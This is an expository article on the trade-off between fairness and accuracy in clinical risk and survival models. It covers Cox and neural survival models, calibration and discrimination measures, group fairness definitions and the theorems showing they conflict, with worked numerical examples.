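# Fairness and Accuracy in Clinical Prediction Models, and Whether Interpretable Survival Models Can Have Both

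## Risk models, survival models and the ways fairness is defined

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's current records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as death, hospital readmission or a heart attack. Some models are formulas short enough to print on a card, and others are neural networks trained on the records of whole hospitals. Many work better for some groups of patients than for others, and the methods that narrow these differences can also make a model less accurate. People who build or rely on these models need to know how much accuracy is lost and whether the loss depends on the kind of model.

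Doctors in England, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, built it from the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 and checked it on another 2.67 million. The doctor enters about twenty facts, including age, ethnic origin, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and neighbourhood deprivation, and the calculator returns the risk as a percentage.

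Doctors use a threshold to turn the percentage into a treatment decision. NICE, the body that writes treatment guidance for England's health service, tells doctors to offer a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people with a ten-year QRISK3 score of 10% or more. Below 10%, they should not rule the drug out if the patient wants it or if the score may be too low. In every case, they should discuss the risks and benefits with the patient first. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues describe a 48-year-old man, a light smoker with migraine who takes corticosteroids. The older version of the score, which did not include migraine or corticosteroid use, put his risk at 6.4%. The new version puts it at 11%, so his doctor would now offer him a statin.

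American guidance uses different treatment thresholds. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the March 2026 guideline, which uses a newer set of formulas called PREVENT. The guideline recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5%, and lists it as reasonable between 3% and 5% after a discussion. These percentages are not directly comparable with the English ones. The PREVENT score behind these thresholds counts only heart attacks and strokes, while QRISK3 also counts angina, which made up 42% of the events in its data.

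A score can also set the order of a queue. In the United States, the MELD score turns blood tests of liver and kidney function into a number from 6 to 40. HRSA's *Questions and Answers About Liver Allocation* explains how this number is used with blood type and distance from the donor to rank the candidates for each donated liver. A score can also prompt a conversation. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months, and clinicians received lists and text reminders about patients whose risk was 10% or more. Conversations about the patient's wishes rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of visits with those patients. The clinicians also received figures comparing them with their colleagues,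 so the increase can't be attributed to the score alone.

A model used to rank patients in a queue only has to put them in the right order, but one used to apply a 10% risk threshold has to estimate the risk itself accurately.

### Survival data

Ideally, a model of ten-year risk would be built from ten years of records on every patient. In the QRISK3 data, the median follow-up was 4.4 years, and only 2.1 million of the 7.9 million patients had ten years or more. Some had fallen ill or died, some had changed doctors, and some had joined too late. A woman who moved away after four healthy years is a censored patient, meaning the researcher knows only that she had no event during those four years. Counting her as healthy for ten years would make the risk look too low. Dropping her would discard four years of evidence and, as Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2016) point out in *DeepSurv*, can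 bias the model.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that uses such partial records. It works with two functions. If T is the time of the event and x stands for the patient's characteristics, the survival function

S(t|x) = P(T > t | x)

is the probability of still being free of the event at time t, so the ten-year risk is 1 − S(10|x). The hazard h(t|x) is the rate at which the event occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it. Each function determines the other: S(t|x) is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up from time 0 to t. A person with a constant hazard of 0.02 per year has S(10|x) = exp(−0.2) = 0.82, and therefore a ten-year risk of 18%.

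Most methods assume that patients who drop out resemble those who stay, at least when their recorded characteristics are the same. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer study in which tumour grade affects both survival and the chance of dropping out. The assumption still holds if dropping out is unrelated to survival within each grade. It fails if the sickest patients stop coming for unrecorded reasons, and researchers generally cannot detect this from the data.

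### The Cox model and two ways to loosen it

The statistician David Cox published the standard survival model in 1972. It gives the hazard as

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(b·x), where b·x = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ.

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for all patients and describes how the hazard changes over time. The factor exp(b·x) is specific to each patient and stays constant over time.

In QRISK3's model for women, the hazard ratio is 1.17 per unit of the ratio of total to HDL ("good") cholesterol, so the coefficient b in the formula is ln 1.17 = 0.157. This means that if two women differ only in their cholesterol ratio, and one's is a unit higher, she develops cardiovascular disease at a rate 17% higher throughout follow-up. A difference of three units multiplies the rate by 1.17³, or 1.60. A hazard ratio is not exactly the same as a ratio of risks. If the woman with the lower cholesterol ratio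 has a ten-year risk of 10%, her survival probability is 0.90. The other woman's is 0.90 to the power 1.17, or 0.884, so her risk is 11.6%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the same hazard ratio gives 55.6%, a relative increase of only 11%.

To find b, the analyst goes to each moment at which some patient i had the event and computes the probability, under the model, that it would be this patient out of all those still under observation:

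exp(b·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b·xⱼ), with j running over everyone still at risk.

The best b maximizes the product of these fractions. Censored patients stay in the sum until they leave the study, so their healthy years count. The baseline hazard h₀ cancels out of each fraction, and the analyst estimates it in a second step. So b alone determines how patients rank by risk, but their predicted percentages also depend on h₀.

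The weak point is the straight line inside the exponential. One extra unit of body mass index has the same effect at 19 as at 39, unless somebody writes the exception in by hand. An additive model replaces each product bⱼxⱼ with a curve learned from the data:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)).

Each curve can be plotted on a single page, with the predictor on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log hazard on the vertical axis. QRISK3 partly takes this approach. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues modelled the effects of age and body mass index as curves instead of straight lines, and let the effects of several conditions vary with age.

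A neural Cox model drops the sum altogether:

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(f(x; θ)),

where f is a neural network and θ its parameters. Any predictor can now change the effect of any other. DeepSurv, which Katzman and colleagues introduced, is the best-known case, and it learns θ from the same fractions that fit an ordinary Cox model. Their simulations show what the extra freedom can bring. They invented patients with ten characteristics, of which only two affected the risk. When the true log risk was a weighted sum of those two, the Cox model and DeepSurv ranked patients equally well. When it had the shape of a hill, highest in the middle and falling away on all sides, the Cox model scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and DeepSurv scored 0.649. The best straight line through a hill is flat. Curves can bend, though, so an additive model could follow a good part of such a shape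 without a network.

All of these forms assume that one patient's hazard is a fixed multiple of another's. Other survival models do not make this assumption, such as random survival forests, which average over many decision trees.

### Ranking well and predicting well

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who have the event above those who do not. Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, so about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk should have the event. Five invented patients and three invented models show how well a model can do on one measure while doing poorly on the other. The percentages are predicted five-year risks.

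| Patient | What happened | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Event in year 1 | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| B | Event in year 3 | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| C | Moved away in year 6, no event so far | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| D | Event in year 8 | 20% | 4% | 40% |
| E | No event by year 10 | 10% | 2% | 40% |
| C-index | | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier score at 5 years | | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The concordance index, or C-index, is the share of comparable pairs in which the patient whose event came first had the higher predicted risk. Five patients make ten pairs. C and D are not comparable because nobody knows whether C had the event before year 8, and C and E are not comparable either. Of the other eight pairs, Model 1 gets seven right but wrongly gives C a higher risk than B, so its C-index is 7/8. Model 2 gets all eight right and scores 1. Model 3 gives everyone the same risk, and since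 a tie counts as half, it scores 0.5.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an event by year 5 and 0 for none, so lower is better. For Model 1 it is (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1²)/5 = 0.14. Model 2 ranks the patients perfectly but has the worst score of the three, because its average prediction is under 6% and two of the five patients had an event within five years. With a treatment threshold of 10%, it would have left patient B untreated. Model 3 gives every patient the same prediction, but it scores better than Model 2 because that prediction, 40%, matches the proportion who had an event.

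The C-index misses the fault because changing the risks without changing their order does not affect it, as da Silva and Alvares (2026) stress in *The C-index illusion*. This also makes the fault easy to correct once somebody notices it, since raising Model 2's percentages while keeping their order would bring them close to the truth. Such an adjustment could not correct a wrong order. The fault is harder to notice than to correct. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims, mostly because they reported ranking while claiming to predict times or probabilities.

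Year 5 was convenient because every patient's status was known, but at year 7 C's status is unknown. The usual remedy is to give extra weight to the patients whose status is known, so that they also represent those who left. If 80% of patients are still under observation at some time, each remaining patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Averaging the score over the whole follow-up gives the integrated Brier score. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) defines both scores on the assumption that the time at which patients leave is unrelated to their characteristics. This is a strong assumption when those characteristics include income or ethnicity.

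QRISK3 has a high C-index, 0.88 in women and 0.86 in men. Its mean predicted ten-year risk was 4.7% in women, against an observed 5.8%, and 6.4% in men, against 7.5%. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues still call the model well calibrated, because predicted and observed risks were close when they sorted patients into tenths by predicted risk. Part of the overall gap may arise because observed risk was estimated as if people who leave a practice were like those who stay. If younger people move more often, that estimate is too high.

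### Three families of group fairness

In the same study, the C-index among women was 0.91 for Chinese patients and 0.85 for Caribbean patients. In people with type 2 diabetes of either sex, it was 0.70. Whether such differences are unfair depends on the definition of fairness, and most definitions in use belong to one of three families. Let G be the patient's group under a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age, and let a and b be two such groups. Let R be the predicted risk, and let Y be 1 if the event happens within the period and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if R reaches the treatment threshold and 0 if not.

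Equal predictions, or demographic parity, means that the model treats the groups alike on average, whatever happens to them later:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b),

or, in terms of the risks themselves, that R has the same mean or the same distribution in both groups. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that in health care this often makes no sense. Age shows why. In the QRISK3 data, new cardiovascular disease was about 200 times as frequent in women aged 80 to 84 as in women under 30, and a model with equal predictions for both would be useless to both. Equal predictions have a better case where the recorded difference between groups comes from unequal access to diagnosis and not from disease.

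Equal error rates look at the outcome first. Equalized odds is the condition

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for y = 1 and y = 0.

With y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, so the same share of people who will have the event is offered treatment in each group. With y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, where the false positive rate is the share of people offered treatment among those who will stay well. Equal opportunity requires only the y = 1 condition. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, argue that which error matters more should depend on the clinical task. For a dangerous condition that needs immediate action, a false alarm is more acceptable than a missed case.

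Equal calibration asks that a given percentage mean the same thing for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = b) = r for every risk r.

Studies often use a coarser check. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, for example, divides each group's mean predicted risk by its observed event rate.

A model can satisfy one family of fairness definitions and fail the other two. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 20% or 5%, doctors treat patients whose risk is 10% or higher, and each group has 1,000 patients.

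| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 20% | 500 (100 have the event) | 200 (40 have the event) |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 5% | 500 (25 have the event) | 800 (40 have the event) |
| Share offered treatment | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 100/125 = 80% | 40/80 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 400/875 = 46% | 160/920 = 17% |

Calibration is exact in both groups, yet half of the people in group b who go on to have the event get no offer, compared with a fifth in group a. A better threshold would not remove this conflict because, as Hoche and colleagues note, no model can meet all such criteria at once. In survival data, Y is also unknown for censored patients, so each measure needs a version that handles censoring. Some measures made for survival models compare accuracy directly, such as concordance imparity, which is the largest difference in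 C-index between any two groups.

These definitions cover the model but not what happens to patients afterwards. Hoche and colleagues distinguish model fairness from outcome fairness, by which they mean equal health outcomes among the people on whom doctors use the model. The cancer trial shows that using a tool can affect groups differently. Among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, conversations rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of visits, a larger relative rise than among other patients.

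Some outcomes are harder to predict in some groups for biological reasons, so a gap in model performance between groups is not always unjust. A developer who wants to act on a gap has to choose between making it as small as possible and making the model work as well as possible for the worst-served group. Developers can close a gap without helping anyone by making the model worse for the best-served group.

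### Readable models and explained models

Here, a survival model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from a patient's data to a risk by reading the model itself. A Cox model can be read as a table of hazard ratios, an additive model as a set of curves, and a small decision tree as a few yes-or-no questions. Size also matters, because a tree with a thousand branches is no easier to read than a neural network.

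Interpretable models are attractive for fairness because readers can see how they treat each group. The QRISK3 table for women gives hazard ratios of 1.76 for Pakistani patients and 0.68 for Black African patients, relative to a reference category of "white or not recorded". About a third of the women had no ethnic origin on record. A reader who thinks white patients and patients with no recorded ethnicity shouldn't be combined can see exactly which numbers to dispute.

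A black box has no such table. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, review methods that explain a black box after it is trained. For instance, SurvLIME fits a small Cox model to the black box's predictions for patients similar to a given patient. The Cox model only approximates the black box, so its explanation can be wrong. A developer might see no effect of race in the explanation even though the network reconstructs race from other entries.

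An easily read model can still be wrong, however. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients with a treatment that protects at first and harms later, as an effective but highly invasive therapy might. Their Cox model did not capture this reversal because it used one fixed hazard ratio for the treatment. A random survival forest did, and post-hoc plots of its predictions showed the reversal clearly. Langbein and colleagues also report doubts about how easy hazard ratios are to interpret, even when all the Cox model's assumptions hold.

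### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Developers often pursue fairness by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ × (difference between groups).

With λ = 0, the model is trained only for accuracy. As λ grows, the gap usually shrinks and the error usually rises. Suppose three values of λ give models with C-indices of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.77, and gaps between groups of 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05. The third model is not worth choosing because the second is both more accurate and fairer. The first two are on the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of models for which no available alternative is better on both counts. Moving from the first to the second cuts the gap by 0.05 and lowers the C-index by 0.02.

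That trade-off between fairness and accuracy applies to one kind of model, one measure of fairness and one measure of accuracy. It may look quite different with the Brier score in place of the C-index. Hu and Chen observe that each survival model generally has its own trade-off, which the modeller can tune. Comparing one fitted Cox model with one fitted neural network is therefore not enough to compare the two kinds of model, since the fitted models may be at different points on similar trade-off frontiers.

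The first question is how much calibration and ranking ability a clinical model loses when its developers make it fairer between groups. The second is whether interpretable survival models lose less than black boxes for the same gain in fairness, and either answer is plausible. A neural network has more ways to satisfy a fairness penalty while still fitting the data, but also more ways to satisfy it on the training patients and fail on new ones. An interpretable model has fewer of both, but its developer can find the term that causes a gap between groups and change it.

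## What mathematics says about when fairness costs accuracy

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,200 patients each, and a score gives every patient a risk of either 35% or 5%. The score is calibrated in both groups, and doctors treat the patients scored at 35%. The groups differ only in how many patients have each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 35% risk | 200 (70 have the event) | 600 (210 have the event) |
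| Patients at 5% risk | 1,000 (50 have the event) | 600 (30 have the event) |
| Event rate | 10% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 70/120 = 58% | 210/240 = 87.5% |
| False positive rate | 130/1,080 = 12% | 390/960 = 41% |
| Mean prediction, patients with the event | 22.5% | 31.3% |
| Mean prediction, patients without it | 8.6% | 17.2% |

As in the earlier example with risks of 20% and 5%, calibration does not make the error rates equal. A larger share of group A's events happen to low-risk patients, so the rule misses more of them, while group B gets more unnecessary treatment.

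### Why the criteria conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts every outcome with certainty or the groups have the same event rate. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same mean prediction in both groups among people who have the event, and the same mean prediction in both groups among people who do not. The last two conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to predicted probabilities.

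The proof is short. In a calibrated score, a group's predictions add up to its number of events. Let x be the mean prediction among patients who stay well and y the mean among those who have the event, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then

group A: 1,080x + 120y = 120, or 9x + y = 1

group B: 960x + 240y = 240, or 4x + y = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 0, and so y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the event rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would be possible. The proof does not depend on how the score works, so it applies to a Cox model, a neural network and a doctor's guess. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal event rates.

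Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result while studying tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. For yes-or-no decisions, the conflict follows from an identity. If p is a group's event rate and v is the share of treated patients who have the event, then

false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

In the example, v is 35% in both groups, so the false positive rate is 0.21 times the true positive rate in group A and 0.46 times in group B. If the true positive rates were made equal and v stayed the same, the false positive rates would therefore be unequal. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated predictions must average 10% in group A and 20% in group B.

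*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proved that a developer can sometimes keep a model calibrated while equalizing one kind of error between groups, but that no method does this better than withholding information at random. The developer takes the group with the lower error and replaces the predictions of some randomly chosen patients with the group's average. To bring the mean prediction among group B's patients with events down to group A's 22.5%, the developer would have to give 78% of group B the group's average prediction of 20%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, doctors would then treat about 467 more low-risk patients. The mean prediction among group B's healthy patients would also rise from 17.2% to 19.4%, further from group A's 8.6%.

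Equalizing the average predictions for healthy patients instead would require a better score for group B here. Group A's average is lower, and giving every patient in group A the group average would raise it only to 10%, still below group B's. Pleiss and colleagues call their own method unsatisfactory because few practitioners would accept coin tosses in health care.

### What equality costs

Doctors who use a 10% threshold implicitly accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each event caught. They would have to treat 700 more patients in group A, all at 5% risk, to raise that group's true positive rate to 87.5%. This would catch 35 more events, with 19 unnecessary treatments for each. They would also have to leave 200 patients in group B untreated, all at 35% risk, to lower that group's rate to 58%. This would miss 70 events and avoid 130 unnecessary treatments, fewer than two for each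 event missed. Both changes do more harm than good by the doctors' standard.

Equalizing average predictions has a different effect. If both groups' predictions average 15%, the model overstates group A's average risk by 5 points and understates group B's by the same amount. Shifting every prediction in a group equally achieves this with the smallest increase in squared error. The overall Brier score would rise only from 0.1075 to 0.1100, and the ranking within each group would not change. But group A's 1,000 low-risk patients would now have a predicted risk of 10% and qualify for treatment.

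More generally, the best prediction from a patient's record X and group G is E[Y | X, G], the event rate among patients with that record in that group. A model that returns this value is called Bayes-optimal. If higher-risk patients gain more from treatment and there is no limit on how many can be treated, the best policy for each group is to treat everyone above the threshold. Changing this policy to equalize error rates means treating some patients who can expect more harm than benefit, or not treating some who can expect to gain. The argument is weaker for donated livers, because moving one patient up the list moves another down.

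*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same assumptions about treatment and shows that even Bayes-optimal models usually perform differently across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of patients. In the example, the Brier score is 0.078 in group A and 0.138 in group B. If the records contain no further information about risk, no model could achieve a lower Brier score in either group.

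### Calibration as a by-product of fitting

Developers often don't need to force calibration within groups, because ordinary training pushes a model towards it. Suppose a model overstates risk by d for every patient in a group that makes up a share p of the population. Subtracting d from those predictions lowers the overall Brier score by p·d². A procedure that minimizes error will make this correction if the model is flexible enough.

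Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) formalized and proved this idea in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. If a model's expected Brier score exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal model by ε, its average calibration error across groups is at most 4√ε, and its calibration error within a group of share p is at most 2√(ε/p). When ε is small, the model is therefore well calibrated in every group that is not too small.

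Fitting a model well does not ensure that error rates are equal across groups. Liu and colleagues measured how far mean predictions differ between groups among patients with the same outcome. For the Bayes-optimal model, this gap is at least the typical difference between a group's event rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of variation in outcomes that the model cannot explain. In the example, the event rates are 5 points above and below the overall 15%, and 84% of the variation is unexplained, so the minimum gap is 4.2 points. The score's gap is exactly this size. Researchers could lower the minimum by adding more informative predictors, but not by adding more patients.

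Their test results matched the theory. They fitted logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to data on the incomes of 48,842 people. As they added training data, the calibration gap between racial groups shrank towards zero, but the gap in mean predictions among people with the same outcome did not. The data were not medical, but the theorem does not depend on the subject.

Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gives everyone in group A a risk of 10% and everyone in group B a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated in both groups if those are the groups' actual rates. Doctors who used it with a 15% treatment threshold would treat all of group B and none of group A.

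### Where the by-product fails

Liu and colleagues split ε into three parts: error from limited data, error from a model that is too simple, and error from leaving out information about the group.

Leaving out group membership reduces accuracy when membership carries information about risk that the rest of the record does not. Suppose patients with identical records have a 5% risk in one group and a 15% risk in another group of the same size. A model without group membership can do no better than E[Y | X], which is 10% for all of these patients. That is correct on average but off by 5 percentage points in each group, and training on more patients will not fix it. Pfohl and colleagues point out that E[Y | X] and E[Y | X, G] are the same when membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what is in the record. They are also nearly the same when the record almost determines membership,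 because a flexible model can then infer it.

The effect of leaving out the group variable depends on the task. In the income data, Liu and colleagues found that calibration by race and sex was only slightly worse without it. Pfohl and colleagues predicted enrolment in public health insurance from US census data, and found that adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

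In diagnosis, adding group membership to a model can improve calibration but make error rates less equal. Suppose a blood test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, whatever their group. The disease affects 10% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. A model that uses only the test has equal true and false positive rates in both groups. But it predicts a 59% chance of disease for everyone who tests positive, when the correct figures are 47% in the first group and 67% in the second. Adding group membership corrects these predictions, but the mean prediction among people with the disease then differs between groups.

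A model can also include group membership as a predictor and still be too simple to capture how the groups differ. If smoking doubles the hazard in a large group and quadruples it in a small one, a Cox model with a single smoking coefficient will estimate an effect close to the large group's and understate the risk of smokers in the small group. Liu and colleagues found that calibration across groups worsened when they removed predictors or held the coefficients closer to zero.

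Small groups are vulnerable because their errors barely affect the overall score. If a group makes up 4% of patients and the model's predicted risks are off by 5 percentage points for all of them, correcting the error improves the overall Brier score by only 0.0001. Even a model flexible enough to fit the group has few of its patients to learn from. Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the calibration error falls only with the square root of the number of patients in the group, so halving the error takes four times as many patients. When Pfohl and colleagues predicted income, their model was miscalibrated for people whose race was recorded as "Other". Adding race as a predictor did not solve this, but fitting a separate model for each group reduced it.

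### When the trade-off shrinks or vanishes

The argument that fairness reduces accuracy holds only if the recorded outcome is the right one and the model is already as good as it can be. Otherwise, a developer may be able to improve both.

Suppose clinics miss half of group A's events, whatever the patient's risk. Group A's true event rate is then 20%, the same as group B's, and the 1,000 patients with a recorded risk of 5% really have a risk of 10%. Doubling every prediction in group A would correct for the missed events. The correction looks like a loss of accuracy because it raises the group's Brier score from 0.078 to 0.100 when predictions are compared with the records, but it lowers the score from 0.133 to 0.110 when they are compared with what really happened. The same can happen when a model predicts a stand-in for the outcome, such as the cost of care instead of the need for it.

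Developers still cannot assume that the trade-off is an illusion. Pfohl and colleagues warn that someone who does not know how the bias arose cannot detect such errors from the observed data. Developers need other evidence, such as a study that tests everyone in both groups for the disease. If the difference in event rates is real, the trade-off remains.

When a model fits a group badly, adding more patients from that group, using a curve instead of a straight line, or including a separate coefficient for that group can improve both accuracy and calibration. These changes should also help a developer who wants to improve predictions for the worst-served group. They will not necessarily equalize error rates, because a better fit brings the model closer to the Bayes-optimal model, which itself has unequal error rates.

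Many models may also have almost the same accuracy, and researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. If the models in the set differ in how they treat groups, a developer can choose the fairest with little loss of accuracy. FAIM, a method for choosing among clinical models, relies on this idea.

The two-group example shows why a small loss of accuracy can allow a large change in fairness. Moving all of a calibrated model's predictions by d raises the Brier score by only d², so closing half the gap between the groups' average predictions raises the score by a quarter as much as closing the whole gap. If the developer accepts a 1% increase in the Brier score, each group's predictions can move 3.3 points towards the other's, which narrows the gap from 10 points to 3.4.

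In this case the developer gains equality by giving up some calibration, which barely changes the overall score. The argument is stronger for models that are all reasonably well calibrated but use different predictors or divide patients differently. With limited data, nobody can tell which of these models is the most accurate, so choosing the fairest causes no detectable loss of accuracy. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to each of them. Choosing well can remove an avoidable gap, but some gap will remain as long as event rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

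These conditions are a reason not to treat every formal trade-off as a choice between values. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) disputes the common view that the formal trade-offs between accuracy and either fairness or interpretability correspond directly to unavoidable conflicts between social values.

### The theory that simplicity harms fairness

The results so far give no reason to prefer one kind of model over another, except that a very simple one may fit some groups badly. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) make the stronger claim that any simple model, in their sense of the word, can be replaced by a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer.

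They consider a ranking used to fill a limited number of places, and assume that a person's true score depends on recorded features and not on group membership. One group is disadvantaged, meaning that it makes up a steadily smaller share of people at higher true scores. A simple model sorts people into cells, each defined by the values of some features while ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Short decision trees do this, as do models that keep only a few predictors and assign each combination of their values its average score. Accuracy is the average true score of those chosen, and fairness is the share of places that go to the disadvantaged group.

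In an invented example, a rehabilitation programme has 100 places for 200 patients. Patients who live near the clinic have a 30% chance of benefiting, and those who live far away have a 10% chance. The advantaged group has 60 patients who live near and 40 who live far away, and the disadvantaged group has 40 near and 60 far. A simple score that ignores distance assigns every patient a 20% chance.

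| How the 100 places are filled | Patients expected to benefit | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score, with ties broken by lot | 20 | 50 |
| Disadvantaged patients who live near first, then by lot | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Simple score plus group membership | 22 | 0 |
| True score, using distance | 30 | 40 |

The second row illustrates the first theorem. Some disadvantaged patients have a better chance than their score indicates, and moving them to the front improves both accuracy and fairness. The general proof involves finding a cell that mixes people with different true scores, then moving its strongest disadvantaged people up or its weakest advantaged people down. The hardest case is a simple model that already puts the two groups in separate cells. This case requires the full assumption about disadvantage, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where a lower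 average score in one group is not enough.

The third row illustrates the second theorem. Without distance in the score, group membership becomes informative, because the average chance is 22% in the advantaged group and 18% in the disadvantaged group. A planner who cares only about accuracy would then give every place to the advantaged group, but would have no reason to consider group membership if they knew how far away each patient lived.

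The incentive to use group membership can be very strong in a short score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a case with three features, in which a person qualifies by having at least two. Suppose 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large second group have each feature, independently. If a planner can look up only one fact about each person and has places for half of them, 97% of the people chosen by group are qualified, compared with 91% of those chosen by any one feature. Group membership is therefore the best single predictor, even though qualification depends only on the features.

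Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, reached a similar result without the assumption about disadvantage. The proof covers simple models that ignore group membership. Agarwal also measures fairness differently, by adding up errors and giving more weight to those that hurt the disadvantaged group, such as rejecting its qualified members. Agarwal chose this measure so that a perfectly accurate model would also count as perfectly fair, which is not true of a measure that only counts places.

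The theorems do not mean that a complex model trained for accuracy will be fairer. The last row of the table shows the most accurate ranking possible, yet it gives the disadvantaged group 40 places, compared with 50 under the simple score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan make the same point about their own example. The ranking that improves on the simple score in both fairness and accuracy has to favour the disadvantaged group openly, placing its members ahead of equally promising people from the other group. This ranking is hardly more complex than the simple score, since anyone could read and apply its rule, which is in the second row. In some cases, the only way to improve on a simple score is to separate people with identical records at random, which doctors might find as hard to accept as the coin tosses of Pleiss and colleagues.

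### How far the theory fits a Cox model

A Cox model with a dozen clinical predictors is not simple in this sense. Twelve yes-or-no predictors allow 4,096 records. A tree three questions deep sorts them into at most eight cells, but a Cox model can give each record its own risk using only twelve coefficients. Kleinberg and Mullainathan exclude weighted sums from their definition and leave open whether their results extend to such sums. One difficulty is that the score of each of their cells always equals the average outcome of the people in it, while people who get the same score from a weighted sum may have a different average outcome. This applies to a Cox model too, because it is built on a weighted sum.

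The theory does apply loosely to the predictors that the model leaves out. If a hospital records a hundred facts about each patient, a twelve-predictor model treats patients alike when they differ only in the other eighty-eight. A neural network with the same twelve predictors does the same. The objection therefore applies to short lists of predictors, and gives no reason to prefer a network to a Cox model when both use the same list.

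The assumption that group membership does not matter once the features are known is also doubtful in medicine. In QRISK3, ethnic origin still changed the estimated hazard after adjustment for the other predictors. The theory could explain this if the ethnic differences stand in for facts the score does not include. They would then be an example of the second theorem, in which leaving out information makes group membership useful.

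The theory assumes that a disadvantaged group has fewer people with high scores. But in preventive medicine, a high score means high risk and leads to treatment, and a deprived group often has more people at high risk. Adding group membership to a score based on few variables would then tend to move that group up the list for treatment. The theory fits better when a high score means a good prognosis, as when doctors rank transplant candidates by how long they are likely to live after the transplant.

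The theorem for models that ignore group membership doesn't depend on which group is worse off. Agarwal's proof also works with the groups swapped, and then gives a more accurate ranking that favours the other group. It shows that a simple model discards information that someone could use to help either group, but not that the loss hurt one group in particular.

For a Cox model, the more immediate danger is the poor fit described earlier. If the model includes a term for each group and has no penalty on its coefficients, its expected number of events in each group matches the observed number in the training data. Its predictions can still be wrong for particular patients, such as the smokers in the small group. A developer who finds this error can correct it by adding a separate smoking coefficient for that group, and the model will still be readable.

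### Simple models among equally accurate ones

When many models fit almost equally well, some of them may be simple. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work by Semenova and colleagues that uses Rashomon sets, which are sets of near-equally accurate models, to judge how likely this is. That work did not consider fairness, so it supports the claim that a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one, but not that it can also be as fair.

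The two arguments are compatible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a better model exists but not how much better it is, so the improvement could be too small to notice. Their proof also assumes that the true scores are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from a limited number of patients, and a complex model may then do worse on new patients.

How much a simple model loses therefore has to be measured in experiments, and the results vary. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes the trade-off between fairness and interpretability as complex and dependent on the data, and finding the best interpretable model under a fairness constraint as computationally difficult. Jo and colleagues found the best small decision trees under such a constraint on standard test datasets, including one on reoffending. For the same limit on the difference between groups, the best complex models were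 about 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees on new data. However, the trees consistently came close to full equality between groups, which the other methods rarely did. A small tree makes less use of its predictors than a Cox model does, so the 4.2 points are not an estimate of what a Cox model would lose.

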